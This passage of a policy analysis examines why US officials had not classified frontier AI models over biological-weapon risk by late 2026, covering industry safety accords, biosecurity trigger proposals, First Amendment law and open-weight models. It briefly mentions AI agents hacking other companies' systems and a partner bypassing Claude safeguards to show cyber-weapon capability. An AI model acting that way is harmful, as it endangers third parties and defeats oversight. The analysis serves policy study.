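Volz quotes two former officials who read the report before publication. Andrew Weber, who oversaw nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes at the Pentagon under President Obama, wanted to limit models with this level of biological ability to trusted researchers. He said it was imperative to deny them to researchers from Russia, China and North Korea. Susan Monarez, briefly director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, said the findings supported concerns that bad actors were covertly using AI to improve their chances of building dangerous pathogens.

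Weber called the cases examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" at work, a stronger claim than Anthropic's evidence supports. He still proposed restricting who could use the models rather than making information about them secret.

The press coverage of the five cases did not quote any serving official or member of Congress. The cases were one part of a 154-page report, and Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* covered them together with an Iran-linked attempt to use Claude to recommend targets among US naval forces. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported the same day on lawmakers' alarm about AI, but the cause was an Anthropic researcher's resignation and warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

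Some experts wanted the government to review models as it does other sensitive technologies, instead of relying on voluntary consultations. Bettelheim and Owens (2026) suggested in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* that CAISI could be the focus of such a system. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told them the public needs to know that someone is reviewing the most powerful models for serious national security risks. Officials could meet that need while classifying the results if they disclosed that the reviews took place.

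Bettelheim and Owens also cite a September survey of over 100 national security experts by the Institute for Security and Technology. Of these experts, 70% thought AI already meaningfully increased the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or would within two to three years. The figure combines the two answers, so it doesn't show how many thought AI had already increased the risk. The experts worried most about pandemics, and less about chemical attacks.

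### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The most prominent federal step of the autumn was the accord that President Trump signed on 29 September with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The accord's title uses Trump's preferred name for AI, which he ordered federal agencies to adopt the same day.

Mascellino lists four layers of controls that the companies accepted:

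1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, during training and after release. The risks to monitor include cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the work and receives the reports.

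The commitment on biology adds little to what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were already doing in 2025. It could matter more for xAI, because Ho and Berg had found no published biological evaluations from that company. But the accord sets no threshold for a serious biological finding and gives the government no role in any of the four layers. The results stay with the company, its auditor and its board, so the accord does not make them government information that officials could classify.

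The accord created no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that he was also considering a 10-person board to police the safety of AI tools, though he named no members.

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described the accord as Washington's response to an alarming run of AI safety failures. In the best-known failures, AI agents hacked into other companies' systems, which probably explains why the accord addresses hacking specifically but only mentions biology. The accord also mentions that laws or regulations may eventually make sense. Dario Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies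 were accepting responsibility.

### Panjabi's case for agreeing on triggers in advance

In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, Panjabi (2026) objected that the accord still left the most important decision, when a risk had become serious enough to act on, largely to the companies themselves.

Raj Panjabi's model is the White House response in 2023, when H5N1 bird flu infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. The national security adviser asked whether to brief President Biden immediately. If a pandemic was starting, the government would have to commit billions of dollars within days. Panjabi advised waiting, because his team had already agreed that sustained person-to-person spread was the sign that would change their minds. They compared data from nearby emergency rooms with data from earlier years and found no unexpected rise. In Panjabi's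 view, agreeing on the sign in advance protected officials from both ignoring a real emergency and overreacting to a false one.

Bill Gates warned that AI crossed several dangerous thresholds in 2026, including one for biological attacks. Panjabi agreed that AI had crossed a line, "but nothing followed", because nobody had decided beforehand what should happen when it did. Panjabi also argued that physical barriers mattered more, because an attacker with a protocol written by a model still needs DNA, equipment and a laboratory.

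He proposed three kinds of evidence to watch for, each with a matching action.

| Evidence | Action |
|---|---|
| Someone without advanced biological expertise uses AI to overcome experimental problems that used to need an expert's judgment | Independent evaluators test models before release, instead of relying on companies' voluntary disclosures |
| Someone orders a dangerous AI-generated sequence from a DNA supplier, or runs it through an automated laboratory | Watermarking and tracing tools for biological design systems |
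| AI substantially reduces the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires | Wider screening by DNA suppliers, at remotely operated laboratories and for benchtop DNA synthesisers |

None of these actions would make anything secret. Panjabi wants independent testing instead of voluntary disclosure, and that would tend to give outsiders more information about models.

The proposal's timing is good, but it is weaker as a set of triggers because two of its three actions would mainly help someone notice the evidence. Without independent tests, officials may never learn that a novice has solved an expert-level problem, so the tests have to start before the trigger that is meant to prompt them. Even with that result, officials would still need to know what to do next.

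The evidence is also harder to recognise than a spreading virus. Someone could argue that the computer-based trial by Zhang and colleagues, in which novices with AI often beat experts, already meets the first condition. The 153-person laboratory trial was too small to show whether the third is met. Officials would need to agree in advance on numbers that define "substantially", or they could lose time during an emergency arguing about what it means.

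Panjabi was right that no finding had triggered an agreed government action, but he slightly overstated the case in writing that nothing followed. The companies had tightened their filters, and the White House had begun its August initiative. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues had recommended agreeing on red lines, with little apparent effect. Experts disagreed about whether AI had crossed the line. Guerra told Owens in August that AI had not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds, whereas Panjabi accepted Gates's claim.

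### The Belfer Center's plan for resilience

Harvard's Belfer Center published a much broader plan in August, *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026). It responds to the spread of abilities that once belonged to state programmes through AI, cheaper DNA synthesis and automated laboratories. Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall, who was Biden's homeland security adviser, led the project. The title refers to the idea that an attack is less attractive if the target can detect it, respond and recover quickly.

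The recommendations cover five areas: prevention, detection, attribution, readiness and response, and long-term resilience. Those on prevention address general-purpose AI models, specialised biological tools, biological data, DNA screening and the regulation of laboratories. Appendices cover new legislation, companies' liability for biological harm, and the Defense Production Act, the law that Biden used in 2023 to make companies report their tests. No chapter or appendix is devoted to classification.

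Panjabi would tie particular measures to particular evidence about AI. Much of what Sherwood-Randall and colleagues cover would be useful regardless of that evidence. A monitoring system that catches outbreaks early works the same way whether a virus came from a bat or a laboratory, and officials can build one without first settling how much chatbots help attackers. Their approach therefore depends less on uplift trials, but it is expensive, and governments tend to lose interest in such systems between outbreaks.

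### Amodei's proposals

Amodei asked for binding domestic and international rules. Around the end of September, he urged the UN Security Council to back a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, Panjabi reports. The Biological Weapons Convention already prohibits developing these weapons by any method, so a new ban would add little to the legal obligations of countries that have joined it. Its value would depend on whether it included a way to check compliance.

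In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed US legislation that would require risk assessments and outside tests, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios reported in December that Sacks had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

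These proposals are about safety and the pace of development rather than secrecy, but the plan could make secrecy easier. If the government employed the evaluators inside the companies, officials could classify their findings. Whether they did so would also depend on the laws on publishing them.

### Bills in Congress

A bill from 2025 raises the same possibility. *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), from Senator Josh Hawley's office, describes a Department of Energy programme to track the risks of advanced AI. Developers would have to submit information about a system to the department before deploying it. The bill covers national security, civil liberties and jobs, not biology specifically. However, the department runs the nuclear weapons laboratories and already tests models in secret for nuclear risks, so its findings about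 biology could easily end up classified too.

The bill's prospects looked poor by September 2026. Gold's sources said the only AI safety bill with a chance before 2027 was a different one, which Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and Majority Leader John Thune were still preparing. Public reports do not show that Congress had passed either bill by early December.

A bipartisan Senate bill on DNA screening did not advance between January and October, according to Panjabi. The White House issued a screening policy on 5 November, the latest known federal measure on biological risk as of early December. The policy binds only federal grantees, so a private buyer can still order from a supplier that doesn't screen. Such a buyer could be the kind of lone attacker that the novice thresholds describe.

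## Why classification has not followed, and what could bring it

By early December 2026, forecasts of secret AI had partly come true. Developers could no longer rule out that their models gave serious help with biological weapons, and the US government had begun to classify some of its own work on frontier models. But the classified work was about hacking, and there is no public sign that officials classified anything a company owned. American law and the drawbacks of secrecy explain much of this restraint. They don't explain why officials acted more forcefully on hacking than on biology, since both apply in much the same way to the two fields.

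### Forecasts and outcomes

| Element | What forecasters expected | What had happened by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Mostly rivalry with China or theft of weights; a biological finding in a few scenarios | Findings about hacking led to the strongest measures; biological findings led to testing, briefings and DNA screening |
| Object | Weights, research methods, the abilities of internal models | The government's cyber benchmark and threshold; nothing known about weights, research or companies' results |
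| Mechanism | A government project, contracts, clearances, a purchase or a new statute | An executive order on the government's own tests, an export letter, voluntary agreements |
| Date | 2027–28 for a government project; 2035 in one illustration | Classified benchmark ordered in June 2026; the later dates are still open |

The forecasts were most wrong about how secrecy would work. In most of them, officials would bring companies into the system of secrecy, with engineers who held security clearances and worked on isolated computers. Officials instead kept their own tests secret and left the companies outside the system.

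Officials may have classified a government report on a model's biological abilities without anyone outside noticing. Classifying a commercial model's weights would be much harder to hide, because engineers without clearances would lose access to them. Even the confidential export letter of June 2026 did not stay secret for long. Anthropic announced it the same day, and Bloomberg published the text four days later, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* The lack of public evidence is therefore a strong reason to think that no weights have been classified, but only a weak reason to think the same of test results.

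### Speech, weights and the Bernstein case

Mark and Scher give the fullest legal explanation. They think the First Amendment, the constitutional protection of free speech, probably covers the algorithms for training and running models, but not the weights. People write algorithms in readable code, discuss them with colleagues and teach them in graduate courses, but nobody discusses trillions of weights one by one. Weights are instructions to a machine, so they are more like object code (the ones and zeros a computer executes) than source code (the text a programmer writes).

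This distinction goes back to Daniel Bernstein's lawsuit over his encryption program. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (May 1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court ruled for him by two votes to one. Judge Betty Fletcher wrote that cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. A rule that required an export licence before publication was therefore a prior restraint. It was unconstitutional because officials had unlimited discretion, could delay a decision indefinitely by referring it to the President, and did not have to defend a refusal in court. The dissenting judge thought encryption source code was more like conduct than speech, because most people want it to do a job and have no interest in reading it.

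The ruling was narrow, and Fletcher stressed that much software is not expressive. That September the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, and the government settled before the rehearing.

Mark and Scher also overstate the decision when they write that the panel refused to protect object code. The judges expressly gave no opinion on object code because Bernstein's program did not involve any. The claim about weights is a reasonable analogy, but no ruling in this case supports it.

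### The test for a ban on publication

Mark and Scher think that enforcing secrecy on private AI research would be a classic prior restraint, the kind of restriction on speech that courts are most reluctant to allow. Classifying the research would not by itself stop publication. The Pentagon Papers, a government history of the Vietnam War, were already classified when the *New York Times* obtained them. The government still had to ask the courts to stop the newspaper from publishing them, and in 1971 the Supreme Court refused.

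Under the usual test, from Justice Potter Stewart's opinion in that case, the government must prove that publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people". Mark and Scher point out that in the *Progressive* case the government could at least show how destructive a hydrogen bomb was. Nobody has demonstrated comparable destruction from AI.

A high-risk designation like those of 2025 would almost certainly fail this test, because a company that cannot rule out a danger has not shown that damage is certain. Any harm would also depend on what an unknown person later managed to do in a laboratory.

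Licensing would be easier to defend. Mark and Scher expect courts to accept a requirement that officials approve a model before release, as long as the scheme had clear standards, quick decisions and access to a judge, and the government had to justify each refusal. They cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful conflict resolution, without requiring proof that an attack was imminent. They think courts could treat AI help with biological weapons the same way.

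American law therefore makes it easier to restrict who gets a model than to restrict what people may publish about it. The 2026 measures roughly followed this pattern but lacked most of the safeguards Mark and Scher describe. In June the Foundation for American Innovation complained in *What Should Be Done* (2026) that nobody, apparently not even the administration, knew the requirements for approval.

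### Why Congress would probably have to act

Officials need a law to act under before they can impose secrecy, and the First Amendment limits what such a law could do. The President's classification order does not cover information the government neither owns nor controls. Mark and Scher found no other existing power that would let an agency classify private AI research.

Mark and Scher doubt that an agency could find the authority it would need in an old statute. Under the major questions doctrine, courts want clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court used the doctrine in 2022 to strike down a climate rule for power plants. Private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024, so Mark and Scher are certain the doctrine would apply. They also think the Defense Production Act is a poor fit, because Congress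 wrote it to secure supplies for national defence, not to stop people from releasing something.

The proposal would model a new law on the Atomic Energy Act. It would also have Congress exempt the new agency from ordinary rule-making. Without that exemption, the White House budget office could take up to 90 days to review a draft rule and another 90 to review the final one, with one or two months of public comment in between. The rule might be out of date by the time it was finished, because newer models could have been released since it was drafted.

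### How far other lawyers agree

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Scher's employer, describes a retitled version of the paper, *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025), as a mentored project outside the team's expertise and "a starting point for future work".

Others agree with Mark and Scher, at least about weights. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, had already argued that even a skilled engineer cannot understand weights by reading them. His paper *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024) allows for exceptions, for instance if people could not use a model at all without its weights. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) also treats the release of weights as conduct.

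The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, disagrees. In comments to the Commerce Department, CDT (2024) argued that the government might have to tailor its policies on open models to satisfy the First Amendment. In a joint letter that Rozenshtein quotes, a group led by CDT and Mozilla warned that export controls on weights could "unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue".

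Scholars also disagree about whether model outputs are protected speech. The law professor Peter Salib thinks they are not, but he lists several colleagues who lean the other way, including two who regard outputs as the speech of the model's programmers. If those colleagues are right, a law barring outputs on a whole subject would restrict speech. The policy writer Dean Ball wants someone to bring the question to court. In *The Once And Future Fable #5*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Ball asking which facts would best show that creating, distributing and using frontier AI is protected expression.

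Lawyers who studied the June export letter found more room for officials to act without Congress than Mark and Scher did. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that existing law lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a licence for activity that may involve weapons of mass destruction. This power seems to suit a biological finding better than a hacking one. The June letter instead relied partly on a rule about foreign military intelligence.

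It is less clear that such a power covers a chatbot. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers weights the cleanest fit for export control, but the weights stay on the company's servers when a customer asks a question. Export law has not traditionally covered foreigners' remote use of American software, and in January 2026 the House passed a bill to change that. The Harvard essay reached a similar conclusion, comparing access to a model with cloud computing. A company sued over the letter on 23 June, but Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which probably made the case moot.

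The law cannot be the whole explanation, because officials have rarely used their secrecy powers over private work even when they clearly had them. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) once described a government decision to classify private nuclear information as the only one of its kind. It later published a correction, reporting that two current and former classification chiefs at the Energy Department could each recall one more case, both involving laser technology.

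### The costs to medicine, commerce and outside checking

Officials had practical reasons not to classify frontier models. A model that might help an attacker can also help design vaccines, and Britain is building a national laboratory on the assumption that many scientists will use such models. American companies sell their models around the world. Controls on weights alone could shut out foreign employees, who, Rozenshtein notes, might include the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. Classifying test results would also prevent outside scientists from finding mistakes in them, and the large laboratory trial suggests that some alarming scores need checking.

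These costs are a good explanation for why officials did not classify whole models. They are a weaker one for why officials did not classify test results, since a government could classify those and leave the product on sale. Officials also accepted large commercial costs in June, when they took two leading models off the market by letter.

### Open-weight models

Classifying a model also does little good if someone else releases a comparable one openly. In *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable*, an essay on biological risk, Sophie points out that nobody can monitor an open-weight model, refuse its users' requests or take it back. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so an American secrecy order would not cover them. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the leading open-weight model was about three months behind the best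 closed models.

Restricting American open models also faces resistance. In an August letter, Microsoft (2026) argued that these models strengthen competition and extend American leadership. Microsoft also defended distillation, in which developers train one model on another's outputs, and favored targeted laws against unlawful copying rather than sweeping restrictions on the technique.

The open-weight objection is strong against classifying weights permanently, but weaker against a short delay. Three months could give DNA suppliers time to tighten their screening, and the gap between open and closed models may be larger or smaller for help with weapons than for general test scores. The objection also doesn't seem to have determined what officials did. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress asked Commerce whether unrestricted open-weight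 models had the same ability that worried it in Anthropic's models. Officials had imposed the controls anyway, and they later exempted open models from their framework. If the argument that controls would be futile did not stop officials from acting on hacking, it probably wasn't the main reason they held back on biology.

### Why biology drew the milder response

The two fields differ most obviously in their evidence. Someone can demonstrate a hacking tool on a computer in an afternoon, whereas the best test of biological uplift took eight weeks in a laboratory and found no clear effect on whether novices finished the work.

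But the government acted on hacking while the facts were still disputed. David Sacks said a trusted partner had shown how to bypass the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 in a way that allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic answered that the method was narrow and had revealed a few minor flaws, which other public models could also find. By the time the government acted, Anthropic had also said that its newest model could probably help experts develop new biological weapons, which is more alarming than anything the novice trial found.

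Officials may have seen no need for compulsion because companies cooperated voluntarily. Companies gave them early access to models, let them test safeguards and briefed them on biological risks. By Sacks's account, officials sent the export letter only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. No comparable refusal over biology is publicly known. Voluntary cooperation is probably the best explanation for why officials didn't use compulsion in 2025. It explains less well why no new restriction is known to have followed Anthropic's disclosure in September 2026 that its filters had let through some worrying work by trained scientists. It also doesn't address the risk from developers who refuse to take part.

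Biology also had no official threshold. For hacking, the June executive order told the NSA to set one, and NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) called such a benchmark the scaffolding for a workable mandatory system, even though the order disclaimed any licensing requirement. No such process existed for biological findings, which is why Panjabi wanted officials to agree on triggers in advance. However, Commerce sent its letter ten days after the order, well before the framework was due, so officials can evidently act without a threshold if they are worried enough. The lack of one for biology may just show that they were less worried about it.

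The White House's cuts to its biosecurity staff had also left fewer people to turn a worrying test result into a proposal for the President, but they do little to explain why models have not been classified. Biosecurity specialists such as Panjabi and Sherwood-Randall have mostly recommended other measures, so a fully staffed office might have responded faster without adding any secrecy.

### What a few events cannot separate

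Hacking differed from biology in several ways. The danger was easier to demonstrate, an official body was responsible for the threshold, the NSA had decades of experience with secret technical work, and the government's own networks were exposed. Any of these could explain the stronger response, and there is no case in which only one of them differed.

Politics makes the comparison even harder. The most forceful measures came from one administration in a single month, and the harshest fell on Anthropic, which the Pentagon had already labelled a supply-chain risk. Just Security reported speculation that officials had singled the company out. The limited release of GPT-5.6 suggests that their concern extended beyond Anthropic, but OpenAI agreed to it two weeks after seeing what had happened to Anthropic.

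A biological case with some of the same features would be more informative. There is no publicly known case of a developer refusing to restrict its model after a government laboratory reached a clear finding. If that happened, officials would have to choose between compelling the developer to do so and doing nothing.

### What would raise the odds

Government-run testing is the most likely route to classification, because officials already own the results and need no new law to classify them. Axios described NNSA's testing of Claude in a top secret environment as paving the way for similar partnerships with other agencies. Classifying the results of biological tests would fulfil the forecasts only in a weak sense, since the model itself could stay on sale.

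A finding that a model can design new weapons at an expert level would make a stronger case for secrecy than a finding that it helps novices. The new design would be information that nobody else has, while a model that helps novices mostly explains material that is already public. Anthropic judged that its 2026 models fell short of expert-level design.

An attack traced to AI help would probably change the politics most. Mark and Scher observe that governments often act only after a catastrophe. The United States, for example, created the Federal Aviation Administration after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. An attack would also give courts the hard evidence they now lack. But it might not lead to classification. If the attacker had used an open-weight model, little would be left to hide, and hospitals and laboratories around the world would need to know what had happened.

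A new statute could extend born-secret treatment from nuclear to biological weapons information. It might also limit how states could regulate AI models. *AI “Born Secret”?*, from Princeton's technology policy centre CITP, argues that the federal nuclear rules may already override state efforts to regulate what models reveal about nuclear and radiological weapons. Defining the information covered would be difficult because much of what an attacker needs to know is also used in ordinary medicine. Anyone prevented from publishing could challenge the law in court.

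### Models that stay inside the company

Developers might also make classification easier by not releasing their strongest models. In November 2026 Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed these models could be released safely, and that staff were debating whether to keep future ones for internal use only. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, but added that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

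A model with no customers is easier to make secret. The developer has no sales to lose, fewer people know what the model can do, and the government may become the model's most important outside user, perhaps under a contract that would let officials classify the work. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) notes that the June order sets no limit on how long the government and a few trusted partners can have a model to themselves. A developer and the government could therefore agree never to release a model more widely.

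Keeping such a model internal would not in itself make it classified. The purpose of keeping it internal is to prevent public misuse, but this also prevents outside researchers from testing it. A spy could still steal the weights, and the company could still use the model to build stronger ones.

### Secrecy for AI research

Some researchers want to go further and restrict the research behind the models. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) considers how countries could verify compliance with an international ban on such research. The ban would aim to stop anyone from building superintelligence before it is safe, not to control biological weapons, but the reasoning applies to any dangerous ability that comes from better models.

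Scher argues that progress depends on computing power, data and algorithms, so if governments limit only chips, researchers will find ways to do more with the chips they have. Probably tens of thousands of people are able to advance the frontier, few enough to monitor. Scher guesses that making the work a crime would cut the effort devoted to it to 1–10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. The paper lists 28 ways to check or support compliance, including rewards for whistleblowers, resident auditors, review of papers before publication and sting operations.

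The same paper contains much of the case against. It cites an analysis of the algorithmic advances used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half with less computing power than eight advanced AI chips provide. Scher considers a cluster of that size effectively undetectable. Many ideas work in small experiments but fail in large ones, so a secret project would eventually need more chips, which would make it easier to find. But AI systems are taking over more of the research, and they are easier to copy and harder to spot than human scientists.

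Mark and Scher add that people can now share or even develop AI on a personal computer, and that secrets leak quickly online. In 2023, top secret American assessments of the war in Ukraine appeared in Discord chat rooms.

Classification could also hinder the international agreement Scher envisions. Inspectors from rival countries would need to see a developer's code and experiments to confirm that it was obeying the ban, but a national secrecy law would normally bar foreigners from seeing them.
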